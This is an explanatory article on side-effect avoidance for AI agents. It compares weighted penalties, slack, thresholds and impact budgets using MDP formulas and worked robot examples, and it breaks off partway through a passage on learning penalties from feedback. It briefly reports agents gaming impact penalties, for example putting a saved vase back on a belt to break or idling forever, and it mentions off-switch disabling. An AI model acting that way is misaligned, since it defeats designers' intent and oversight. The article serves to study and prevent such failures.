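# Slack and impact budgets as alternatives to weighted penalties for AI side effects

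## Side effects and the weighted penalty

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an agent causes that isn't part of its task. If people don't want the change, it is a negative side effect. To get an agent to do its task with few negative side effects, a designer needs a numerical score for side effects and a rule for trading that score against success at the task. The usual rule subtracts a weighted penalty for side effects from the task reward. Two alternatives, slack and impact budgets, replace the weight with a limit.

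*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the standard illustration, a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for that, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every kind of damage in advance. An objective that covers one aspect of the world can imply indifference to all the others, so a tiny gain on the task may justify a major disruption elsewhere. Such disruptions tend to be bad rather than neutral, because the world may already reflect what people want.

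Milder cases occur in ordinary products. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Software agents can also do lasting damage. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) reports that they now have tools for irreversible actions such as sending emails, executing code and modifying databases.

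Some side effects are easy to avoid once the agent has information about them. A self-driving car that splashes pedestrians can take a dry road, if there is one. If every road to the destination has puddles, someone has to set a rule for how much travel time to trade for keeping pedestrians dry.

### Policies and returns

Most work on this problem describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (where the robot and the box are, whether the rug is clean), a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

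A policy, π, is a complete rule of behaviour: for every state, it fixes which action the agent takes, or with what probability it takes each one. A discount factor, γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The task return of a policy is the total discounted reward that the policy earns on the task, averaged over everything that chance might do. Side-effect cost is the same kind of total, with a number c that scores side effects in place of the reward r:

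$$J_{\text{task}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \qquad J_{\text{side}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Both are averages over runs. A policy with an average side-effect cost of 1 may have a cost of 1 in every run, or a cost of 10 in one run out of ten and zero in the rest.

### Impact measures and baselines

A designer can write c by hand or have the agent learn it from people's corrections. To cover side effects that nobody thought of, researchers use an impact measure, a formula that assigns a penalty to an action by comparing the resulting world with a baseline, such as the world had the agent done nothing. The choice of baseline matters a great deal, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses small grid worlds to show what can go wrong.

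When the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent can have an incentive to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent penalized for such changes takes the dish off the belt. The inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, removes that incentive but creates another. In a grid world where the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks, the vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. With most of the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

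*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that same step. This solved the problem with the vase, but the baseline isn't always harmless. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) points out that doing nothing in a car about to enter a bend means a crash. The baseline also removes good reasons for an agent to undo the effects of its actions. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a robot that opens the front door on its way to the shops, letting in a wind that will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and after that it gains nothing by closing the door.

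Given a baseline, the measure still needs a way to say how far the world has moved from it. Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, looks at which states the agent can still get to. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is 1 when the agent is already there, shrinks with the number of steps needed, and is 0 when no route exists. The measure averages the loss of reachability over all states s, comparing the current state s_t with the baseline state s′_t:

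$$d_{\text{RR}}(s_t; s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Breaking a hundred vases therefore costs more than breaking one, because it closes off more states. Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. For each goal i it takes Q_i(s, a), the best return the agent could still achieve on that goal after action a, and compares it with the same figure after doing nothing (∅):

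$$d_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The absolute value penalizes the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them, which discourages it from disabling its own off-switch. The goals need not resemble anything people care about. Five randomly generated goals were enough in a small grid world, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later showed that one was enough in large environments based on Conway's Game of Life.

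An impact measure can still measure the wrong thing. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may well choose a reaction that releases a small amount of poison over one that releases a large amount of oxygen. Changing the size of the penalty does not help, since the plant either stands idle or risks releasing poison. Slack and budgets would not help either, because they rely on the same measure. The discussion below takes the side-effect measure as given and covers how to trade it off against the task.

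### The weighted penalty

The weighted penalty does this with one number, the penalty weight λ, which is zero or greater. The agent looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_\pi \; J_{\text{task}}(\pi)-\lambda\, J_{\text{side}}(\pi)$$

In practice, designers subtract the penalty at each step, replacing the reward r with r − λ·c. The result is still an ordinary reward function, so any method that solves ordinary MDPs will solve this one, which explains much of the rule's popularity. Krakovna and colleagues also gave a principled reason for using a penalty. A robot walking from one place to another should go around a vase, while a robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and both breakages are irreversible. A flat ban on making the starting state unreachable would rule out the omelette however much anyone wanted it. A penalty can outweigh the few seconds saved by walking through the vase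 without outweighing the large reward for the omelette.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the weight works. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) is the source of the setting, in which a robot has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible and dirties a rug that its designers forgot about. The robot's four plans are to stay where it is (Wait), go the long way round (Detour), push the box along the edge of the rug (Edge) or push it straight across (Straight).

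| Plan | Task return | Side-effect cost | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Detour | 6 | 1 | 5.5 | **5** | −1 |
| Edge | 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 | −21 |
| Straight | 10 | 6 | **7** | 4 | −32 |

Detour scores 6 − λ, which beats Wait's zero when λ is below 6. Straight scores 10 − 6λ, which beats Detour when λ is below 0.8. So Wait scores highest when λ is above 6, Detour when λ is between 0.8 and 6, and Straight when λ is below 0.8, with ties at 0.8 and 6. Edge never scores highest, because it beats Detour only when λ is below 1/3 and beats Straight only when λ is above 1.5.

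Each threshold is the task return gained per added unit of side effects. Going from Detour to Straight gains 4 points of task return and adds 5 units of side effects, or 0.8 points per unit, so the robot switches once λ falls below 0.8. The weight λ is the number of points of task return that the robot would give up to avoid one unit of side effects.

The effect of a given λ depends on the scales of the task reward and the penalty. At λ = 1 the robot takes Detour. If the designer doubles every task reward, the task is the same and an agent without a penalty would behave as before, but Detour now scores 12 − 1 = 11 and Straight scores 20 − 6 = 14, so the robot drives over the rug. To restore Detour with the same relative margin, the designer has to double λ as well. Turner and colleagues proved this generally for their own penalty: multiplying the task reward by a positive constant leaves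 the best policy unchanged if λ is multiplied by the same constant. Their measure divides out the scale of the auxiliary goals but not that of the task reward. In their grid worlds the agent never reached the goal when λ was above 1, because finishing earned a reward of 1 and incurred a penalty of exactly λ. The threshold would have been 2 if finishing had earned a reward of 2.

### Complaints against the weight

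In real tasks, the reward and the side-effect penalty are rarely in the same units. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that in the box-pushing problem, the task reward may be measured in time and the side-effect cost in the price of cleaning a rug. If the 10 points for Straight stood for seconds saved, rewriting the reward in minutes would divide every task return by sixty, and at λ = 1 the robot would stand still.

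Designers therefore find the weight by trial and error, which can mislead them. Turner and colleagues suggested starting from a cautious setting and lowering λ until the agent does something useful, which should reduce the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. Lindner and colleagues object that a step of fixed size may jump straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. For example, the box-moving robot waits at λ = 7. A designer who then cuts the weight by a factor of ten, to 0.7, gets Straight and never learns that Detour was available. A finer search would have found Detour, which is the best plan over a wide range of weights, but the designer cannot know how fine the search must be. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty in each grid world and kept the one that scored best on a performance function hidden from the agent. This is a fair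 way to compare impact measures, but a designer who already had such a function outside a grid world would have little need for an impact measure.

The most detailed evidence on tuning penalty weights comes from deep learning in general. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried twenty penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The fourteen smallest left the average near 50%, reaching 54% at most, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They concede that a finer sweep might well have hit the target. In another example, they needed seven full training runs to find a good weight for a network that had to do without half of its parameters. Neither experiment involved side effects, but the difficulty carries over, because a weight sets the rate at which one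 objective is traded for another, while the designer usually cares about how much of each results.

The weighted penalty does not fix those amounts. Suppose the robot runs at λ = 1 and takes Detour every day at a side-effect cost of 1, then finds a sofa blocking the long way round. Straight now has the best score, so the side-effect cost rises from 1 to 6 with no change in the weight. At λ = 5, the same sofa makes the robot wait, and the task return falls from 6 to zero. Under a fixed weight, a system will cause any amount of side effects if the task return is high enough, and give up any amount of task return if the side effects are severe enough. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that weighting may come with no guarantee on the task. Ramirez and colleagues object that it sets no limit on side effects, and add that a stated limit helps with accountability because anyone can check it against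 what the system does. Raising a limit is also a visible decision, whereas lowering a weight relaxes the requirement too but can pass for routine tuning.

A weighted penalty is still sometimes the right choice. Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend penalties for soft preferences, where no clear threshold exists, and a preference about a little dirt on a rug may be one of these. If the owner would trade one unit of dirt for one point of speed at any level of either, λ = 1 expresses the preference perfectly, with or without the sofa. The alternatives are for people who find it easier to state an acceptable amount of a side effect than a rate for trading it against performance.

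With slack, the designer sets how much task return the agent may lose relative to the best achievable, and the agent minimises side-effect cost within that allowance. With an impact budget, the designer instead limits the side-effect cost, and the agent maximises task return within that limit. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* already mentions impact budgets in passing.

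## Securing the task first, with slack

Slack relaxes an older, stricter rule called lexicographic order, which ranks options the way a dictionary sorts words. A dictionary looks at the second letters of two words only if the first letters match. Similarly, a lexicographic order can compare two plans by task return and look at side-effect cost only if the task returns are equal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines the order for any number of objectives, with two options ranked by the first objective on which they differ.

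Under a strict order that puts the task first, the box-moving robot drives straight across the rug, because no other plan returns 10. If a new route returned 9.99 and left the rug clean, the robot would still ignore it. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only settings where people cannot trade one goal off against another, which may be uncommon.

Slack loosens the order by δ points of task return. If V* is the best task return that any policy can achieve, the agent solves

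$$\min_\pi \; J_{\text{side}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi)\ge V^*-\delta,\qquad V^*=\max_\pi J_{\text{task}}(\pi)$$

With δ = 0, this reduces to the strict order. In the example, V* is 10, and the robot's choice depends on δ as follows.

| Slack δ | Minimum task return | Plans that qualify | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Above 7 | Straight | Straight |
| 3 to below 4 | Above 6, up to 7 | Edge, Straight | Edge |
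| 4 to below 10 | Above 0, up to 6 | Detour, Edge, Straight | Detour |
| 10 or more | 0 or less | All four | Wait |

Edge does not have the highest score at any penalty weight, but the robot chooses it when the slack is between 3 and 4, provided the robot cannot pick between plans at random.

The designer sets δ in the task's units and doesn't need an exchange rate between seconds and the price of cleaning a rug. If every side-effect cost doubled, the robot would make the same choices, because only the ranking of the four costs matters here. If the designer doubles the task rewards, however, δ has to double too.

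Slack protects the task return but doesn't limit side effects, as the earlier sofa example shows. With δ = 4, the robot takes Detour, which has a side-effect cost of 1. Once the sofa blocks that route, the robot takes Edge, which has the lowest side-effect cost of the remaining plans that return at least 6. The task return stays above the minimum, but the side-effect cost rises from 1 to 4.

The rule also doesn't penalize the agent for using slack. With δ = 4, the robot gives up 4 points to keep 5 units of dirt off the rug, but it would give up the same 4 points to keep off a hundredth of a unit. A designer who picks a large δ should therefore expect the agent to keep using slack as long as doing so reduces side effects at all.

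### Slack and fixed thresholds

A designer can also set a minimum task return directly, without reference to the best achievable return. *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) does this in an example where a hungry ass stands between two plates of food. If the ass goes to one plate, a thief may empty the other. The ass needs a critical amount of food, R_crit, to survive, and beyond that it wants to lose as few plates as possible. The paper caps the return from eating at R_crit, so all policies on which the ass survives tie on the first objective. The number of stolen plates then decides between them.

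For the box-moving robot, a threshold of 6 and a slack of 4 both lead to Detour. If a weak battery halves every task return, Detour returns 3, Edge 3.5 and Straight 5. No plan reaches the threshold of 6, so no plans tie, and the rule of Gábor and colleagues picks the plan with the highest task return, Straight, which takes the robot over the rug. With a slack of 4, the minimum acceptable task return falls to 1, so the robot still takes Detour.

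Slack does worse if the task's returns double instead. Detour now returns 12, above the threshold of 6, but Straight returns 20, so a slack of 4 sets the minimum at 16, which excludes Detour, and the robot crosses the rug. With a slack of 40% of the best return, the robot would take Detour in all three cases. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes absolute slack, a fixed distance from the best return, from relative slack, a ratio.

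A threshold makes sense when a known amount is enough, as with food. If the designer cannot predict how well the task can go but can say how far below the best possible result is tolerable, slack makes sense instead.

Thresholds are also awkward to compute with. MDP algorithms evaluate a policy one step at a time, and Gábor and colleagues found that this could not easily be done for a return with a cut-off. They instead apply the cut-off at every step, which gives a lower bound on the true value. Suppose a policy leads with equal probability to twice the critical amount of food or to none. It meets the threshold on average, but if the cut-off is applied before averaging, it appears to provide only half of what the ass needs. Gábor and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may therefore miss the best solutions.

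### Slack at each decision

Slack raises a similar difficulty because it limits a total that builds up over many decisions. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) dealt with this by giving each decision its own small allowance. Its model, the lexicographic MDP (LMDP), is an MDP with several reward functions in order of priority and a slack for each. The order may differ between parts of the state space. For example, in a car that can drive itself on some roads, avoiding the effort of driving may come first when the driver is tired, while travel time may come first when the driver is alert. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein later applied the model, with slack, to negative side effects.

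To solve an LMDP, Wray and colleagues adapted value iteration, a standard method for ordinary MDPs. Value iteration starts with a guess at V(s), the best return achievable from each state s, and improves the guess in repeated sweeps. In each sweep it calculates a value for every action, made up of the immediate reward and the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

$$Q_i(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big]$$

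It then replaces V(s) with the highest of these values. Each sweep reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the guesses converge on the right answer. The subscript i identifies the objective, since an LMDP has a separate reward function R_i for each one.

Lexicographic value iteration does this for one objective after another and removes actions in between. For a robot that puts its task first, it starts with the task values. In each state it then deletes every action whose task value is more than η below the best, where η is the local slack. Finally it runs value iteration on side-effect cost, using only the actions that are left. In general, if A_i(s) is the set of actions still available in state s for objective i, the set for the next objective is

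$$A_{i+1}(s)=\Big\{a\in A_i(s)\;:\;\max_{a'\in A_i(s)}Q_i(s,a')-Q_i(s,a)\le\eta_i\Big\}$$

Wray and colleagues tried the method on road maps of parts of ten American cities. The car could drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour, and an alert driver became tired with a probability of 0.1 at each transition. They allowed 10 seconds of slack in the expected travel time to favour roads where the car could drive itself. In their Boston example, the policy sends an alert driver along a direct route and a tired one along a longer route that the car can drive by itself.

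Across the ten maps, lexicographic value iteration took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as a weighted sum of the same objectives. On the largest map, a section of New York City with 3,608 states, it took about four and a half hours on an ordinary processor, compared with about four hours for the weighted sum. A graphics processor cut the lexicographic run on that map to under nine minutes.

Wray and colleagues also proved how small η has to be to keep the total loss within δ. Every action that survives the deletion has a task value within η of the best. An agent that takes such an action therefore loses at most η now, plus whatever it loses from the next state onwards, discounted by γ. The same is true at the next state, and at the one after that, so the total loss is at most

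$$\eta+\gamma\eta+\gamma^2\eta+\dots=\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

Setting η = (1 − γ)δ makes this sum equal δ. The guarantee holds from every state, including states the agent reaches only by bad luck.

The bound assumes that the agent loses the maximum allowed at every step, forever, which makes it much stricter than necessary for agents that face only a few hard choices. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 10, the local slack η is 0.5. Suppose a robot could avoid trampling a flower bed by taking one detour that loses it 3 points, and it loses nothing anywhere else. The total allowance of 10 would cover three such detours, but even one exceeds the local slack, so the robot tramples the flowers.

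Wray and colleagues describe their bound as a worst-case guarantee that designers can relax in practice. Relaxing it can go wrong too, as a variant of the box example shows. Suppose that at each step the robot either takes one of its three routes to the end or waits one step and chooses again. With γ = 0.95, waiting one step reduces the best achievable return by 0.5, from 10 to 9.5. Taking Edge loses 3 points, and taking Detour loses 4.

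A designer willing to give up 4 points in total gets η = 0.2 from the formula. Every option except Straight loses more than that, so the robot drives over the rug. If the designer raises η to 0.5, the robot may also wait for a step. Waiting causes no side effects and leaves the robot with the same choice one step later, so it waits forever. Its task return is zero, a loss of 10 points when the designer meant to allow 4. No value of η produces Detour, because any η large enough to permit Detour also permits waiting, whereas a slack of 4 over the whole run does produce it.

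### Slack over the whole run

Wray and Zilberstein soon revised the method with Luis Pineda in *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences* (2015). According to *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022), that paper showed that deleting actions state by state can give a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (Li and Sun, 2017) makes the same criticism, but adds that lexicographic value iteration works well empirically and does badly on problems designed to defeat it.

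The slack causes the problem. Under a strict order, η is zero, so the losses at successive steps also add up to zero, and deleting actions one state at a time does no harm. Li and Sun proved that for problems with a fixed number of steps, working backwards from the last step and keeping only the actions exactly tied for best gives an optimal policy. Shakerinava and colleagues proved similarly that for discounted problems without slack, a policy that takes the lexicographically best action in every state is optimal from every starting state.

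A very small tolerance is nearly as safe. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) still prunes actions one objective at a time, keeping those within a small ε of the best. Over h steps, the loss on the first objective can add up to at most hε. That is harmless when ε is meant to treat near-ties as ties, but it is a poor way to let the agent give up a meaningful amount of task performance to avoid side effects.

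The exact method applies the slack to the total. Pineda and colleagues turn the problem into a series of constrained MDPs (CMDPs), each of which optimises one total subject to limits on others. Each solution supplies a limit for the next problem:

1. Maximise task return with no constraints. For the box-moving robot, this gives V* = 10.
2. Subtract the slack. With δ = 4, the minimum task return is 6.
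3. Minimise side-effect cost among policies that return at least 6. This gives Detour, with a cost of 1.
4. If there is a third objective, such as noise, add the slack for side effects to that cost of 1. The result is a ceiling on side-effect cost. Then minimise noise subject to both limits, and continue in the same way for any further objectives.

Each of these problems is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to optimise and all the limits are weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns are not the actions themselves but x(s, a), the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s during a run. Once these numbers are known, the expected total of any reward or cost is a simple sum. Step 3 becomes

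$$\min_{x\ge0}\;\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\ge V^*-\delta$$

together with equations that make the agent leave each state as often as it enters it, apart from the start and the goal. For a discounted task, x(s, a) counts later visits for less. To recover the policy, the designer divides x(s, a) by the total for state s, which gives the probability of taking action a there.

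*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) offers a parallel in agents that maximise reward under a safety constraint. In one example, an agent that must choose from a list of safe actions at every step earns a reward of 0, while one that only has to meet the constraint on the expected total does so and earns 1/2.

This greater freedom weakens the guarantee, because the slack now limits only the average loss from the starting state, and the policy may do much worse from other states. A robot with δ = 4 could complete its task perfectly in nine runs out of ten and lose 40 points in the tenth, if that were the best way to reduce side effects. With η = (1 − γ)δ, the local method would keep the robot's expected loss to at most 4 points from any state. Shakerinava and colleagues also note that the best policy in a constrained MDP may depend on where the agent starts, so a designer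 who moves the robot's charging station may have to plan again.

### When a solution exists

A limit on a total can make a problem impossible to solve. Miura and colleagues proved that slack avoids this under two assumptions in stochastic shortest path problems, where the agent incurs an undiscounted cost for each action until it reaches a goal. They assume that at least one policy is proper, meaning that it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, and that every improper policy has an infinite expected cost on the first objective from the starting state. A problem with slack then has an optimal policy that is proper.

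The proof goes through the objectives in order. The best policy for the first objective loses nothing on that objective, so it satisfies any slack of zero or more. The second problem therefore has a feasible policy, and so its linear program has an optimal solution. That solution must reach the goal, because its cost on the first objective is finite and any policy that might miss the goal has infinite cost. The same argument applies to the third objective and each later one.

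The second assumption concerns only the first objective. This matters for side effects because a robot that stands still forever may cause none. If the first objective is travel time, standing still forever takes infinite time, so no finite slack allows it. In the discounted box example, however, waiting forever loses only 10 points, so a slack of 10 allows it.

When a designer sets the limits of a constrained MDP by hand, a limit that is too tight may leave no policy that satisfies them all. Slack avoids this problem, which Miura and colleagues see as an advantage when nobody knows a sensible limit in advance. They add that some problems are easier to state with fixed limits.

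Their theorem does not guarantee a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. The best policy under slack may have to choose between actions at random. A designer may still prefer a deterministic policy, for instance because people need to interpret it. Pineda and colleagues used an earlier result for constrained MDPs to show that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems with no known efficient method. If the policy may choose at random, linear programming finds the best one in polynomial time.

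### Exact planning in practice

Miura and colleagues compared exact solutions with lexicographic value iteration on three kinds of problem. In the first, a vehicle searches a grid for a survivor, with rescue time as the first objective and fuel as the second. In the second, a car drives round a track, and its objectives, in order of priority, are to finish quickly, avoid changes of velocity, and stay out of unsafe places. In the third, a hybrid car has to choose both its route and when to run its petrol engine.

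In the rescue problem, lexicographic value iteration produced sudden jumps in time and fuel as the researchers raised the slack, while the exact method traded one for the other in smaller steps. The hybrid car showed a similar pattern. On one of the three racetracks, lexicographic value iteration did not trade any time for the other objectives, although its results on those objectives did not differ significantly from the exact method's. On the other two tracks, both methods reached similar values, but those from lexicographic value iteration fluctuated more.

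These differences are far from "arbitrarily worse", and the comparison does not test the version of the method that has a guarantee. The problems are undiscounted (γ = 1), so the formula η = (1 − γ)δ would give a local slack of zero. Miura and colleagues instead compared the methods with η equal to δ, which gives lexicographic value iteration the looser limit because it may lose that amount at every decision. The results suggest that a designer who relaxes the bound can often get a reasonable policy, but will find it hard to predict the effect of a small change in η.

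Exact planning used to be slow because the linear program covers every state, including those no sensible policy would visit. Miura and colleagues replaced the linear program with heuristic search, which begins at the starting state, uses optimistic estimates for states it has not yet explored, and expands only the states that the current best policy would reach. Their faster versions also reuse estimates from the first objective when solving for later ones.

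On an open racetrack with 74,636 states, the full linear program took 6 to 15 minutes, depending on the slack. Every version of the search finished in under a minute and generated fewer than 4,500 states. In the rescue problem, the bigger grids had about 89 million states or more. The full program solved none of these within the limits of an hour and 2 gigabytes of memory. The search methods solved 17 to 28 of the 30 random instances in each setting, typically after generating a few thousand states.

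The search saves time only if it can skip most of the states. On a winding track with 14,270 states, it generated about half of them or more, and at small slacks it was no faster than the linear program. It was faster only at the largest slack, where its best version took 18 seconds and the linear program took 159. On a third track, the simplest version took more than six times as long as the linear program at the smallest slack, because its estimates gave too little information about which states to skip.

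## Planning experiments on negative side effects

The methods above need a side-effect cost for every action before planning begins, which a designer who forgot about the rug cannot supply. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) combines slack with a way of learning the cost after deployment. Saisubramanian and colleagues extended the work in 2022. Their agent starts with an MDP that describes the task accurately but omits side effects.

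One remedy would be to rewrite the task reward. For a self-driving car that engineers have already tested for yielding to pedestrians, this would mean taking the car out of service and testing it again, in case the new reward has upset the old behaviour. The method instead leaves the task reward alone and adds a second reward function, in three steps:

1. The agent collects data on the penalties for its actions, either from people or by exploring.
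2. It fits a model to the data. The model predicts a penalty for every action in every state, including those that nobody has commented on.
3. It plans again with the task as the first objective, the predicted penalty as the second, and a slack of δ on the task.

Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons for using a lexicographic order. The task has priority in the settings that interest them, the two objectives may have different units, and a weighted sum needs tuning and may give no guarantee on the task. The different units and the need for tuning would be equally good reasons for an impact budget, but the task's priority and the guarantee that goes with it favour slack in particular.

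The method covers side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. It assumes that each side effect results immediately from a single action, that the same action in the same state always causes it, and that it doesn't stop the agent from finishing the task.

### Estimating the slack

To help with the choice of δ, Saisubramanian and colleagues propose an algorithm that finds the smallest slack with which the agent can avoid side effects altogether:

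1. Solve the task without regard to side effects. The best return is V*.
2. Disable every action that causes a side effect, in each state where it does so.
3. Solve the task again with the remaining actions. The best return is now V_clean. If the agent can no longer complete the task, return δ = ∞.
4. Otherwise, return δ = |V* − V_clean|.

If Detour, the long way round, left the rug clean, its side-effect cost would be 0 instead of 1. The robot's best return would be 10, or 6 without Edge and Straight, so the algorithm would give a slack of 4. In the original example, Detour dirties the rug a little, so the algorithm disables all three routes, the box can't reach the other side, and the slack is infinite.

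These two cases illustrate the distinction between avoidable and unavoidable side effects. A side effect is avoidable if some policy, however inefficient, completes the task with zero probability of causing it, and unavoidable otherwise. Dirt on the rug is avoidable even if the only clean route is ten times as long as the direct one, though the owner may prefer the direct route. When the side effects are unavoidable, or the estimate exceeds what the user will tolerate, the user has to choose δ.

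The estimate, V* − V_clean, is the smallest slack that allows a plan without side effects. V_clean is the best return of any such clean plan. With a smaller slack, the minimum task return is above V_clean, so no clean plan meets it. With exactly this slack, the best clean plan meets the minimum, and an agent that minimises side-effect cost will choose it or another clean plan.

Step 2 requires information about which actions are harmful. The agent lacks this information at first, so a designer can use the step only after feedback has come in. Errors in that feedback can make the slack wrong. If the agent hasn't learned that an action is harmful, the algorithm leaves that action enabled, so V_clean may be too high and the slack may be too small to avoid the harm. If the agent wrongly classifies a harmless action as harmful, the slack may be too large, or infinite.

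### The estimate and local slack

The minimality proof treats δ as an allowance for the whole run, but both the 2020 and 2022 papers describe the LMDP with the local slack of Wray and colleagues, η = (1 − γ)δ, which limits the loss at each decision. The published formulas imply that the estimated slack is never enough under this local limit, though this is an inference that neither paper states.

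The bound of δ on the total loss comes from adding up losses of η over an endless run. If the task ends after T steps, the sum stops there, and the total loss is at most

$$\eta\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1})=\delta\,(1-\gamma^{T})<\delta$$

Every clean plan loses at least δ, because δ is the loss of the best one. So whenever δ is above zero, the pruning removes every clean plan that finishes the task. If the run length is random, the same argument works with the average of γ^T in place of γ^T.

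The shortfall can be small when a clean plan spreads its loss evenly over a long run, but it is large when the loss comes from one decision, as with the flower bed earlier. If a clean Detour loses 4 points at the first step, the robot needs a δ of 80 when γ is 0.95, which is twenty times the estimate, and a hundred times the estimate when γ is 0.99.

*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) tested planners on two grids, of 4×1 and 4×2 cells, where a robot had to push a box over a rug. The robot could keep the rug clean by first wrapping the box in a protective sheet, at an extra cost of 5. The total slack was also 5, but with γ at 0.99, the local slack, which limits the loss allowed at each state, was only 0.05. The LMDP planner failed to avoid the side effect even with a perfect model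 of which actions were harmful. A planner that applied the slack to the whole run wrapped the box.

Larger grids gave much the same result. On 15×15 grids, the LMDP planner had a perfect model and a slack of 15% to 25% of the task's value. It still caused a side effect in about 97% of runs in a box-pushing problem and in all runs in a driving problem, practically the same rates as an agent that ignored side effects.

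This is hard to reconcile with the earlier papers, which report large reductions from what seems to be the same method. The difference may be partly due to how side effects were measured. Srivastava and colleagues counted the runs with any side effect, while the earlier papers reported the average penalty. If a robot dirties one patch of rug instead of five, the average penalty falls, but the run still counts as having a side effect. The earlier experiments also used γ = 0.95, which makes the local slack five times as large for the same δ.

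Even so, the numbers are hard to reconcile. In the earlier driving problem, a car avoids splashing by slowing down, which costs 2 units per move instead of 1. The pruning keeps a slow move only if η is at least 1 and δ is at least 20. A δ of 20 equals the discounted cost of driving at full speed forever, while the estimated slacks were typically within 15% of the cost of the trip. The agent could still have gone round some puddles at little cost. The solver, a lexicographic variant of the heuristic search algorithm LAO*, may instead have applied the slack in some other way. Neither paper explains how the solver applied it.

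### Learning from feedback

The 2020 and 2022 experiments used five versions of each problem on 15×15 grids, with results averaged over 100 trials. In box-pushing, each action takes one unit of time. Pushing the box incurs a penalty of 10 on one kind of surface, 5 on a second kind, and none on a third. In driving, speeding through a puddle incurs a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise.

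The agent learned the penalties from several kinds of feedback, most of which came from a simulated person.

| Feedback | What the agent receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The exact penalty for a randomly chosen action and state | People can rarely give exact numbers |
| Strict approval | A yes or no for a random action and state, with a no for any side effect | Mild and severe side effects look the same |
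| Lenient approval | The same, but with a no only for severe side effects | The agent never learns about mild ones |
| Corrections | A better action whenever the person interrupts a run | Someone has to watch all the time |
| Demonstrations | Complete runs by a person, to compare with the agent's own plan | States outside the demonstrations remain unknown |
| Exploration | The penalties for actions that the agent tries out | Trying actions may be unsafe outside a simulator |

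Approval, corrections and demonstrations don't include a numerical penalty, so the agent records an acceptable action as 0 and an unacceptable one as a fixed penalty. In these experiments, that was the largest penalty in the problem. With corrections, the agent treats every action other than the suggested one as unacceptable in that state. With demonstrations, it assumes its own plan was harmful wherever the person did something different. Both assumptions can be wrong, since a state often has several harmless actions.

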